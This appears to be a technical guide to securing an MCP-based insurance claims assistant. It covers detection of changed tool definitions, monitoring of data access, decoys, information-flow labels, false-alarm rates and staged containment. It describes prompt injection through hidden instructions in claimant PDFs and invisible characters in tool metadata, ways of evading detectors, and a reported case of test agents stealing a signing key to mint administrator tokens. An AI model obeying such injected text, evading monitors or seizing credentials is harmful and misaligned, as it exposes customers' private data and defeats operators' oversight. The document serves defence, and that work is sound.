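The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls and see which tools the model has. But after a change notice, its sequence ends when the client has fetched the new list, with no approval step. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) criticised the previous version of the specification for the same gap. The paper also warned that an approval screen may omit characters that the model receives, so a person could approve a tool description containing an invisible instruction.

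Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners in *SchemaCaps* and ran four of them. They found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts to accept more parameters, though they couldn't determine this for two of the eight. The editor VS Code keeps an approval for as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. The scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, and a Vercel developer kit can flag any change but leaves the check off by default.

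An unapproved tool can arrive in several ways. An MCP server can add a tool to its list or edit an existing tool's definition. The application can restart and install the newest release of a server package instead of the tested one. A second server can offer a tool with the same name as an approved one, because MCP recommends unique names only within a single server.

An MCP server can also move to a different host while keeping its name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official public registry of MCP servers and found 8,900 entries with more than one published version, of which 370 (4.2%) had changed hosts. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but an installed client gets no notice and can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

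### The check, step by step

1. Fetch every page of the tool list when the application starts, after each notice or reconnection, and whenever the stored list expires.
2. Put each definition in a standard form. A server can write the same definition with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces between them, so the program sorts the fields and removes those spaces. It leaves the text inside the fields alone, including invisible characters.
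3. Compute one hash for the whole definition and one each for the description, the input schema and the annotations.
4. Look up the approved hashes by server address and tool name together, since the name alone may not be unique.
5. If a hash differs, classify the difference.
6. Hide any new or changed tool from the model and refuse calls to it until somebody approves it.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared stored hashes of registry descriptions with fresh ones and found 781 mismatches. Thirty-four were false because one program had stripped surrounding spaces before hashing and the other hadn't.

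The separate hashes allow a program to sort most differences without a person:

| Difference | How the program recognises it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | No entry in the baseline | New abilities, and new text in the model's context |
| Reworded description | Only the description hash differs | New instructions to the model |
| Wider parameters | The schema accepts calls that it used to reject | The model can do more with an approved tool |
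| New permission | The tool drops its read-only hint or asks for broader access | The tool can change or reach more data |
| New server address | The address differs from the baseline | Somebody else may receive the calls |

"Wider" needs a definition, because the test that developers normally use answers a different question. Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [*S*′] the set for the new one. The new schema is backward compatible if

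[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′]

meaning that every old call still works. For an approval, what matters is whether the new schema allows anything the old one didn't. Let *K* be the arguments that determine what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs, and let π_*K* pick out the combinations of values that these arguments can take. Ameur and colleagues let an approval survive only if

π_*K*[*S*′] ⊆ π_*K*[*S*]

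An omitted argument counts as having its declared default value, or the value "absent" if it has no default. For example, the `execute_command` tool of the package Desktop Commander accepted only a command and a time limit. The next release also accepted `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. This changed the allowed values of `shell` from only "absent" to "absent" or any text. Every old call still worked, but a security rule written for one shell no longer controlled what could run.

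A program can't always detect a change to a tool by checking its arguments one at a time. Suppose a tool requires either a file's ID or its path, and an update removes that requirement. Each argument could already be omitted if the other was given, so checking them separately would miss that a call can now omit both, in which case the server selects the file.

### The claims assistant gains a parameter and a tool

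Suppose the insurer's approved `check_cover` tool takes the text of a claim and a policy number. In standard form its input schema is:

```json
{"additionalProperties":false,"properties":{"claim_text":{"type":"string"},"policy_id":{"type":"string"}},"required":["claim_text","policy_id"],"type":"object"}
```

One Tuesday the supplier adds an optional `callback_url`, an address to which its server will send a copy of the result:

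```json
{"additionalProperties":false,"properties":{"callback_url":{"type":"string"},"claim_text":{"type":"string"},"policy_id":{"type":"string"}},"required":["claim_text","policy_id"],"type":"object"}
```

The same server also starts to offer a tool called `export_history`. The gateway's comparison, with invented and shortened hashes, looks like this:

| Tool | Approved hash | Hash on Tuesday | Result |
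|---|---|---|---|
| `get_claim` | 7c1e | 7c1e | Available |
| `draft_letter` | d208 | d208 | Available |
| `check_cover` | a94f | 03bd | Blocked: wider parameters |
| `export_history` | none | 5e20 | Blocked: new tool |

The description of `check_cover` hasn't changed and every old call still works, so a check of descriptions or compatibility would not have stopped the update. Without the block, an instruction hidden in a claimant's PDF could cause the model to enter an outsider's address as `callback_url`.

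The assistant can keep using its other two tools, because the baseline allows any subset of the three. A reviewer can then approve the new version, approve it on condition that the gateway rejects every call containing `callback_url`, or refuse it. Until the reviewer decides, the gateway could keep `check_cover` working by showing the model the old definition, but the calls would run on server code that nobody at the insurer has tested.

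The gateway must hide `export_history` as well as refuse calls to it, because a tool's description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. The reviewer should also find out why the tool appeared. The supplier may have released it to everyone. But a tool list can depend on the caller's permissions, so somebody may instead have widened the rights of the insurer's service account, which would be a second violation.

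### Tests of the comparison

Ameur and colleagues built a gateway of this kind and staged four attacks in which a schema widened after approval. In one, a deployment tool that had accepted only the test environment began accepting others. All four attacks succeeded against a client without checks and a client that checked only compatibility. Hash comparison and the new rule each blocked all four. The new rule also caught six real updates the researchers replayed, including the `shell` parameter. The gateway added about half a millisecond to each call.

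These attacks used a script in place of the model, and the script always followed the injected instruction. The results therefore show which calls the gateway allows, but not how often a real model would try to make them. The gateway is also a prototype that handles only one local server at a time.

Comparing schemas is harder than comparing hashes. In a benchmark of 600 artificial changes, 330 gave a tool more power, and an earlier version of the researchers' rule silently accepted 27 of these. Most of the misses involved a removed field, which the rule treated as harmless even though the server would now choose the value. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, nor any of 333 in a second set. A hash comparison would have detected the removed fields, but the schema rule sends fewer changes for review.

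A scanner can help a reviewer read a new definition, but it can't replace the comparison. Kraishan's scanner searched the source code of 14,353 registered servers for suspicious patterns and found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of servers have instructions obvious enough for the scanner to recognise, but attackers could have disguised others. In a hand-checked sample, only 56% of the scanner's findings were real, and only 17% of its command injection findings were. Scanning a server once also can't detect a rug pull that happens later.

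### Changed code behind an unchanged definition

The postmark-mcp package copied emails to its developer without any change to its definition. Ameur and colleagues tested several rules against a staged attack of this type, and all of them failed to detect it, including full hash comparison.

If the server runs on the customer's own machines, the customer can pin its code. A lock file records the exact version and hash of the package and all its dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. Pinning only the main package isn't enough, because a fresh installation may bring in a newer and possibly compromised dependency. Kraishan estimates that at least 2.75% of the scanned servers have dependencies that their developers hadn't pinned or verified. A customer can avoid unplanned changes by building the complete server once and always deploying that copy, but must schedule updates to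 avoid missing security fixes.

The insurer can't pin the supplier's `check_cover`, but it can test the tool's behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, store a tool's responses to a bank of test inputs when the customer approves it. Later, they send a secret random selection of *m* inputs again and compute the average difference

Δ = (1/*m*) Σ *d*(new response, stored response)

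where *d* runs from 0 for identical responses to 1 for completely different ones. The method ignores fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, and rejects the tool if Δ is too large. For tools that always give the same answer to the same input, a test for exact equality needs fewer probes.

Chen and colleagues tried this on ten tools with altered behaviour. With 32 probes, exact comparison rejected eight in more than 99% of trials, and with 64 it rejected those eight every time. It always accepted the other two because none of the stored inputs triggered the change. It raised no false alarms on unaffected tools. In a separate experiment with an agent, the check reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted tool output from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent's success rate was the same with and without the check, so a quality monitor would have missed the corruption.

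Whether any probe triggers the changed behaviour matters more than the number of probes. If an update alters the response to 5% of inputs, 64 random probes all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04. If it alters only the response for one particular policy number, they will almost certainly miss it. Probing would also have missed the postmark-mcp attack, because sending an extra copy of each email didn't change the tool's response. Detecting that kind of attack requires monitoring what a tool sends and where it sends it.

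### Signed and versioned definitions

MCP has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, point out in their catalogue of 38 threats. A customer can compare a definition with last week's but can't prove who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension in which the provider signs each definition together with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client then works through these cases:

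1. If the signature is invalid, reject the tool.
2. If the version is the approved one but the hash differs, report tampering and ask for approval again.
3. If the version is newer, ask for approval.
4. If the version is older, apply a local policy that allows it, warns about it or blocks it.

In the published pseudocode, the program stores an older version of a tool as approved unless the policy stops it, so an attacker could bring back a version with a known flaw. A client should block older versions by default.

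Signatures protect against outsiders who alter a definition or imitate a provider, but not against a provider that turns hostile, because it can sign the harmful version itself. The proposal also allows a definition to include a hash of the tool's technical interface, so that a changed interface requires a new version. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have left that interface, and so its hash, unchanged.

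Bhatt and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and prototype code. These show that a client can carry out the checks, but not how many rug pulls the checks would stop or how people would respond to the approval requests. Tool definitions in the July 2026 specification have no signature field, so a customer who wants one has to agree on it with each supplier.

### Approved tools that are harmful together

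An attacker may be able to exploit a combination of tools without changing any of them. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) noted in a March post that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. The post quotes a reader's suggestion to label each tool by whether it reads private data, brings in untrusted content or can send data out. The runtime would then require approval before any session could combine all three properties.

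The claims assistant's `get_claim` tool returns private files that contain text written by claimants, and its `check_cover` tool already sends claim text to an outside company. Under the approved definition, a malicious PDF could at worst cause the assistant to send the wrong claims to a supplier that the insurer knows. With the `callback_url` parameter added, the claims could go to anyone. This small change is much more dangerous here than it would be in a system without private files.

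Applied literally, the suggested rule would also block the assistant's normal work, because nearly every claim file contains both private and untrusted text. The insurer would need an exception, such as allowing `check_cover` to send only the open claim, and only to the supplier's address. The insurer should also write the labels itself, because under the specification, clients are not to trust a server's annotations unless they trust the server. The suggestion is untested, but labels keep the work manageable, because adding a fourth tool doubles the number of possible subsets from 8 to 16, while a program that uses labels needs only three more facts.

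### How often tools change

The share of harmless changes determines how much work the check creates. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that more than half of the original tools had changed or disappeared. Other measurements from 2026 followed different parts of the system:

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameur and colleagues | 604 releases of 39 server packages, January 2025 to September 2026 | 1,197 changed input schemas and 907 added tools |
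| Liu, Hu and colleagues | 9,273 versions of 515 servers | 32.5% of the original tools modified and 22.1% gone by the latest version |
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry entries with several versions | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | 19,099 registry entries over 89 days | About 12% changed within 30 days |
| Chen and colleagues | 59 tools on 16 servers, tested eleven times over eleven weeks | 7 changed their responses although the version was pinned |

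The two registry studies' results are closer than they look. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version, and the figure drops to about 21% when all 21,643 servers are counted. Bharti found that about 25% of entries changed at least once in 89 days. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so neither study could measure the changes that a definition hash detects. Package histories show those changes, but not when customers installed each release. The probing study comes closest to what a customer would experience, but it is small, and a changed response isn't necessarily harmful.

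Changes are also unevenly distributed. In Bharti's data, 5% of the servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and new entries changed several times as often in their first week as in their tenth. A customer could therefore avoid a lot of reviewing by choosing suppliers with a stable record and waiting a few weeks before adopting a new server.

### Re-approval and approval by habit

Every request for approval takes time, and a reviewer who has approved fifty harmless changes may not read the next one closely. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" as a threat in its own right. For the releases they examined, Ameur and colleagues counted how many requests each rule would have produced for existing tools:

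| Ask for approval when | Requests |
|---|---|
| The description or input schema changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The schema widens in any argument | 645 |
| Old calls would stop working | 617 |
| The schema widens in an argument whose name looks sensitive | 413 |

Every rule would also have triggered requests about the 907 added tools. The compatibility rule triggers nearly as many requests as the rule for any widening, but about the wrong changes. It flags updates that break old calls but not updates that add power, such as the `shell` parameter.

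The researchers found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument affecting what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. They don't report that any were malicious. Such changes would make up about one request in 26 under full hashing, and one in eight or nine under the rule for any widening. Two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that a name-based filter flagged.

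That filter reduces requests from 645 to 413, but it failed to recognise 10 of the 76 changes. If reviewers never see those 10, the filter helps only if getting fewer requests makes reviewers at least about 15% more likely to notice a dangerous change (76/66 − 1). Nobody has measured this effect.

The rule for any widening also does not detect reworded descriptions. A customer who added a description hash to it would get between about 1,450 and 2,000 requests, depending on how often descriptions and schemas changed together, so most of the apparent reduction in requests compared with full hashing could disappear.

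Even a benign update can make an agent perform worse. When Liu, Hu and colleagues had a language model modify servers in ways that resemble real updates, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models are no longer the newest and the updates were simulated, but the result is a good reason to rerun the acceptance tests as part of each approval.

With only three tools, the insurer can hash everything and have a person read every difference. An organisation with hundreds of servers probably can't. It could pin the servers it runs itself and review all their changes together at each planned upgrade, so that unexpected review requests come mainly from remote tools. The gateway should block all changes to remote tools until someone reviews them, and reviewers should use the schema comparison to decide which to read first. The delay would then fall mostly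 on harmless updates, and reviewers would see a new `callback_url` before corrected typos.

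## Detecting unexpected data access

An approved model can use approved tools to read records unrelated to its task. The claims assistant's `get_claim` tool can fetch any open claim, so an instruction hidden in one claimant's PDF could make the assistant collect a hundred others. Every hash in the baseline would still match. To detect this, the insurer needs a record of what the assistant read, for whom, and where the data went.

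### Linking a request to its data

Suppose a handler asks the assistant for a letter about claim 5530. A complete (invented) trace would contain the following items, each logged with the same request number:

| Item | Example | Where the insurer can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Handler 27 | Application login |
| Agent | Claims assistant, instance 3 | Identity system |
| Credential | Token for handler 27 and claim 5530, valid for ten minutes | Identity system |
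| Tool call | `get_claim`, claim 5530 | Gateway |
| Records returned | Claim 5530 and two attachments | Database audit log |
| Destinations | The model's endpoint; the supplier of `check_cover` | Gateway and outgoing network proxy |

The trace needs to include the records each call returned, because the same call can return different records at different times. A search for "whiplash" may return three claims today and thirty next month. The model's endpoint counts as a destination because everything the assistant reads is sent there in a prompt. If a gateway switches to a host run by another company, it also sends claim files to that company.

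Tool-call records can be incomplete for agents that run code. An agent may log one call to a script that then opens 500 files. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore records system activity from outside the agent's process.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often show an agent's call as if the user had made it. A delegated credential avoids this by naming both the user and the agent. In a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed credentials, the `act` field identifies the agent acting for the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the credential also include the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. When several agents share a task, *SARC* (2026) requires the trace to show which agent planned an action, which carried it out and which rules applied. This information is lost if a coordinating agent logs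 only a summary of another agent's work.

### What a shared credential hides

The claims assistant reads the database through a single service account, so each read can be traced to the assistant but not to a handler. If a reporting script also used the account, its reads would be indistinguishable from the assistant's in the database log. An investigator could try to match reads to requests by time, but that fails if five requests were running in the same second.

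A shared account also weakens access control. If the account can read every open claim, the database can't stop handler 27 from reading another team's claims. SC Media's *AI control points* recommends checking whether the requesting user, rather than the service account, has the right to read each document.

The same problem is common in MCP servers. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the database behind such a server receives only the server's identity, not that of the agent that made the call. They analysed 6,137 servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had no authorisation check or reused an earlier authorisation for later callers. This figure doesn't measure how often anyone exploits the weakness.

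Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids passing a client's token straight through to another service, partly because this breaks the audit trail. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to check that each token was issued for them. But a server can follow both rules and still use one database account for all callers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the service credentials and the agent never sees them. The intermediary can log the user and the agent with each database query.

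### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares each log entry with the baseline. It might check whether the claim is open, whether the destination is on the list, or whether the assistant has read fewer than 500 claims this hour. A program can run these checks before the call goes through, so the same rule can block a call as well as report it. Some rules cover whole sessions. Bounded Agents, a system in the access-control survey, tracks a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

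Whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, so rules can settle cases that behaviour alone can't. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with a harmless "twin" that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections to a different service. A detector that ignores the service's identity can't tell them apart.

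A rule that matches the baseline exactly should raise few false alarms, mostly from out-of-date information, such as when a claim closed a second before the assistant read it. Rules that approximate what they look for can also be precise. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that searched prompts to coding assistants at Uber for text that looked like a password or key, using known patterns and a measure of randomness. The rule flagged 212 suspected credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. That figure doesn't measure how many credentials the rule missed.

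A fixed rule also misses patterns of access that its writers didn't anticipate. An attacker who reads 400 open claims an hour could copy 4,000 in ten hours without exceeding the hourly limit of 500.

### Departures from past behaviour

A statistical detector learns what is usual and flags large departures from it. For a count *x* with past mean μ and standard deviation σ, the simplest score is

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

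If the assistant usually reads 200 claims an hour with a standard deviation of 40, an hour with 400 reads has a *z*-score of 5, which most detectors would flag. A legitimate month-end review could produce the same score.

Other detectors learn the order of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses past gateway logs to work out which tools normally come at which stage. It checks first that a new session follows a familiar order, then that its content meets certain conditions. A medical assistant that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear specialist fails the second check even if its calls come in a normal order. For the claims assistant, a burst of `get_claim` calls after `draft_letter` would fail the first check.

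Detectors can identify attacks much better when they read the content of tool calls. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained one type of detector twice on the same benchmark. The detector had an AUC of 0.640 when it used tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments, and 0.917 when it used the text of the arguments and responses. The text helped because most attacks changed what the tools received or returned, not which tools the agent called. In one test run, however, the content-based detector caught only 37% of attacks that changed the arguments alone. An agent reading claim 5531 instead of 5530 is an example of such a change.

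Learned detectors also depend heavily on their training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) trained five detectors on one benchmark, and all of them performed at chance level on another (AUC 0.47 to 0.52). Detectors that had learned tool names lost their advantage once about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, a realistic problem because tools change often. Adding 1,200 characters to the text an attacker had planted cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%, though the paper didn't test whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

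### Decoy records

A decoy record, or honeytoken, is one that no legitimate task should read, such as a claim by an invented claimant. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), skilled attackers recognise generic decoys, so a decoy has to look like the organisation's real records.

The insurer should put its decoys among the open claims, since a fixed rule already covers the closed ones. Suppose it has 4,000 open claims, of which 20 are decoys. Someone who reads a fraction *q* of them at random hits at least one decoy with a probability of about

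1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰

The chance of reading at least one decoy is 1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997 when 1,000 claims are read, but only 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18 when 40 are read. Decoys are therefore likely to reveal bulk copying but will usually miss a targeted read. The insurer would also have to keep decoys out of handlers' work lists and out of reports that cover every claim.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on attacking AI agents, using two small models and a mock records service. When the service leaked a real key, the agent used it and ignored the decoys in both sessions that had them. In a separate study, a fake key replaced the leaked one, and agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leaked key without replacing it also stopped the theft in all 20 sessions, but the decoy identified the attacker and triggered the revocation of its access.

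*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts decoy tools with names like `admin_shell` in the list that a model sees. It claims 100% precision for them, reasoning from the design that no harmless request leads to such a tool. But in Ghifiardi's experiments with decoy keys, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt and still used the decoy, which appeared to be a leaked key. An alarm from a decoy is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but not proof.

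### Permitted reads followed by forbidden sends

The assistant may read claim 5531, which is open, and may send text to the supplier of `check_cover`, but it is not allowed to send text from claim 5531 while working on claim 5530. Information-flow tracking detects a breach of this rule by labelling data and checking the labels when data leaves the system.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that keeps a label ℓ for the whole conversation. When a message with label ℓ_m arrives, the new label is

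ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ ℓ_m

where ⊔ combines the restrictions of both. If each label is a set of claim numbers, ⊔ is the union of the sets:

| Step | Label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads claim 5530 for the handler | {5530} | Permitted |
| A hidden instruction makes it read claim 5531 | {5530, 5531} | Permitted, because the claim is open |
| It calls `check_cover` for claim 5530 | {5530, 5531} | Blocked, because only {5530} may go out |

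The label persists even if the model rewords the text, which a search for copied phrases would miss. Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that data can also influence a model's decision without appearing in its output, or stay in the agent's memory until a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, tracks these routes as well. It traced data from source to destination substantially better than an earlier label-based method on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks.

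Labels can be too broad. If the assistant reads claim 5531 for a good reason, such as both claims concerning the same accident, every later call is labelled with both claim numbers, even if it contains nothing from 5531. One remedy is to find the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, which gives a narrower label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that methods that run the model several times, or replace data with trackable variables, slow agents down substantially. It lists rules for safely relaxing labels as an open problem.

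*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) focuses on outgoing data. Its system, FlowSeal, marks all private records at the start and checks for leaks when the model calls a tool that writes or shares data. It classifies the destination and gives a checker every record that may have contributed to the message, so the checker can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text. The checker returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could itself reveal something about the records.

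### Two violations in 200,000 calls

Even a seemingly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 calls a day, of which two are violations. The detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls:

true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms: 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200

share of alarms that are real: 1.8 / 201.8 ≈ 0.9%

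In general, if a share π of calls are violations, *d* is the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*)

For half the alarms to be real here, *a* would have to fall to about 0.00001 × 0.9, or one false alarm in 111,000 harmless calls. To show with 95% confidence that *a* was this low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 330,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

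Benchmarks make detectors look more precise than they would be in deployment, because they contain so many violations. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were. At the 2% attack rate, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found the same effect when detecting agents' failures. Precision was at least about 97% in a test where 87% of runs failed, but one of the detectors would have a precision of 6% if 1% failed.

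Fixed rules and combined signals can change the result considerably. The next table keeps the 200,000 calls and two violations:

| Method | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statistical detector alone | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| The same, followed by an automated investigator | 1.75 | 53 | 3% |
| Two independent detectors, which must both raise an alarm | 1.62 | 2 | 45% |
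| The same, but they share a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 1.62 | 20 | 7.5% |
| A fixed rule that covers one of the two violations | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |

The investigator's error rates come from *SIR-Bench* (2026), where an AI agent kept 97.1% of true security alerts and rejected 73.4% of false ones. The other rates are invented: the second detector catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of harmless calls, and the fixed rule is wrong once in ten million calls.

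The two rows with paired detectors differ only in whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Two detectors that both measure volume will both wrongly flag the month-end review. A volume detector and a flow label are less likely to share an error, so a flag from both is stronger evidence of a violation. The fixed rule has by far the best precision but misses the other violation.

The company should therefore let rules and decoys raise alarms on their own, and use statistical scores mainly to rank the remaining events. *Structural Baselines Matter* recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. If staff can review 20 a day, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01%, and the company has to accept a lower detection rate.

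### Controlled evaluations and production traffic

Most published false-alarm rates are far above 0.1%. The table gives the better results from several evaluations. The TraceAegis figures are calculated from its published precision, detection rate and accuracy.

| Study | Data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (TraceAegis) | Simulated clinic agent | 96% | about 3% |
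| Liu and colleagues (TraceAegis) | Simulated purchasing agent | 93% | about 7% |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval, 4,402 agent sessions | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak | ATBench, 999 agent sessions | 61% | 21% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift, synthetic sessions | 68% | 4.5% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDojo, recorded benchmark runs | 88% | 3.8% |
| Li and colleagues | ADR-Bench, 302 tasks | 67% | 0 of 260 |

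None of these tests used ordinary production traffic. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on logs from a company's production system, where it caught 132 of 140 anomalies that the company's own security testers had planted. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.9% after setting separate thresholds for different levels of risk. The test used synthetic data flows, 5% of which were violations of known types.

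Results on general security logs are similar. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested detectors on 51 anomalous and 24 normal scenarios. The standard tools Wazuh and OpenSearch detected only 16 and 13 of the anomalies, with one false alarm between them. The best language model detected 45 and raised two false alarms. A single false alarm in 24 normal scenarios is already a rate of 4%, so a test this small can't show whether a detector would be usable on 200,000 calls a day.

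The evaluation of ADR at Uber includes real traffic. ADR collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls of coding assistants on more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. A cheap model screens every session, and a stronger one investigates the suspicious ones using the tools' source code, company policies and information on known attacks. Analysts judged 34% of the resulting alerts to be real, 17% real but harmless (mostly the company's own security tests) and 49% false.

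These figures are much better than the 0.9% in the example, partly because leaked credentials, the most frequent real finding, are fairly common at Uber. The detection rate in production is unknown because analysts labelled only the sessions that the system sent them. The zero false alarms on ADR-Bench would have been a poor guide to the workload, because with only 260 harmless tasks, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/260, or 1.2%, which is over 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions.

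### Detailed logs, and hosts that keep none

A detector that reads content needs a copy of what the assistant read. For the insurer, that copy includes medical reports and bank details, so the log becomes a second claims archive that the insurer has to protect. Leaving the content out can weaken detection, as on one benchmark where Zavrak's AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.640.

However, much of the monitoring doesn't need content, because fixed access rules, decoys and simple flow labels can work from record numbers, identities and destinations alone. The insurer could keep those for a year and the text of flagged sessions for a few weeks. Even without the text, the log shows which handler opened which claim and when, so the insurer would be monitoring its staff as well as the assistant. Uber keeps its agent logs for 13 months, removes secrets where possible and gives only security staff access.

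If the host stores no requests, as at Prime Intellect, the insurer can still detect unexpected reads because they happen in its own database. To establish which claims were sent to the host in prompts, however, it needs its own gateway log. Keeping one gives up some of the privacy that a host without logs was supposed to provide, although the insurer holds the log itself.

A host can also check requests as they arrive without storing them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes decoy documents with hidden marks that a filter recognises before the model processes the text. The mark reveals nothing about the document's content, and the filter raised no false alarms in the tests. A thief could remove the mark by having another model paraphrase the document, but this would change its wording. The host must agree to run the filter,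 and the contract should state whether the host may record alarms.

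## Automatic containment and the handover to incident response

Someone may take hours to respond to an alarm that goes off at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. At OpenAI in July 2026, more than five and a half hours passed between an alert and the first stopped run. Containment is any action that limits harm immediately, before anyone knows the cause. A program can often do this in seconds, but programs also act on false alarms, and some of these mistakes are expensive. The insurer therefore needs several responses of increasing severity and a rule for which ones a program may carry out without human approval.

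### Six steps for the claims assistant

| Step | Trigger | Effect | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one call | The call breaks a fixed rule or a flow label, or gets a high anomaly score | The gateway makes the call wait; other work continues | A reviewer releases or rejects it; after 15 minutes without an answer, the gateway rejects it |
| Remove a tool and restore the last approved definitions | A definition or package hash differs from the baseline, or a new tool appears | The model sees only approved definitions of the remaining tools | A reviewer approves the new version, or the insurer reinstalls the pinned one |
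| Revoke a credential | Somebody uses it from an unknown machine or reads a decoy claim with it | The database refuses the account | The insurer finds out how the credential leaked and issues a new one |
| Cut outbound traffic | Claim data is about to go to an unlisted address, or has already gone | The network proxy blocks every destination except the model's endpoint | The insurer reopens one destination at a time |
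| Move to an approved fallback model | Refusal probes, attestation or routing counts point to a swap | The gateway sends new requests to another model in the baseline | The original endpoint passes the full acceptance tests |
| Stop the system | Independent detectors agree, or an earlier step fails to take effect | Handlers write their letters by hand | A named person approves the restart |

The gateway doesn't have to take the steps in order. It goes straight to the fallback for a suspected model swap, and may never go past the second step for a changed tool definition.

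Most of these actions also appear in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the guide that November. The guide lists disabling tools, rolling back the model, revoking leaked keys and isolating systems. Apart from sample playbooks for a few attacks, it doesn't specify which alarm should lead to which action, so the insurer has to decide.

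Revoking a credential helps only if the intruder can't make another. On 13 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environment stole the key that its software package service used to sign access tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate run found key material that the earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could issue new credentials whenever they wanted. The third step should therefore include replacing any signing key that the intruder could have read.

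### Why the fallback needs approval

The claims assistant's baseline allows no fallback model, so if the model is swapped, the insurer can currently only stop the assistant. If the gateway switched to whatever model was available, the assistant would still be in a state outside *A*.

Suppose the insurer approves an older model as a stand-in, but only for drafting letters without access to claim files. When the gateway switches to the older model, it should withdraw file access before changing the model. Otherwise, the older model would briefly have access to the claim files, which the insurer has forbidden.

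An intruder who controls the host may also control a fallback model running on it, so the fallback should run on a different host. The gateway should also start new conversations, because the old ones contain text from the suspect model. The insurer has to keep testing the fallback while it is idle, or it may discover during an emergency that the provider has changed that model too.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends rolling back to an earlier model or a safe snapshot. This is good advice for an organisation that holds the weights, but a customer of a closed model can roll back only while the provider still serves the old version. The insurer may also have had a good reason to drop that version from its baseline.

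### When a machine should act without asking

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that an action prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. The expected gain from acting is

*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

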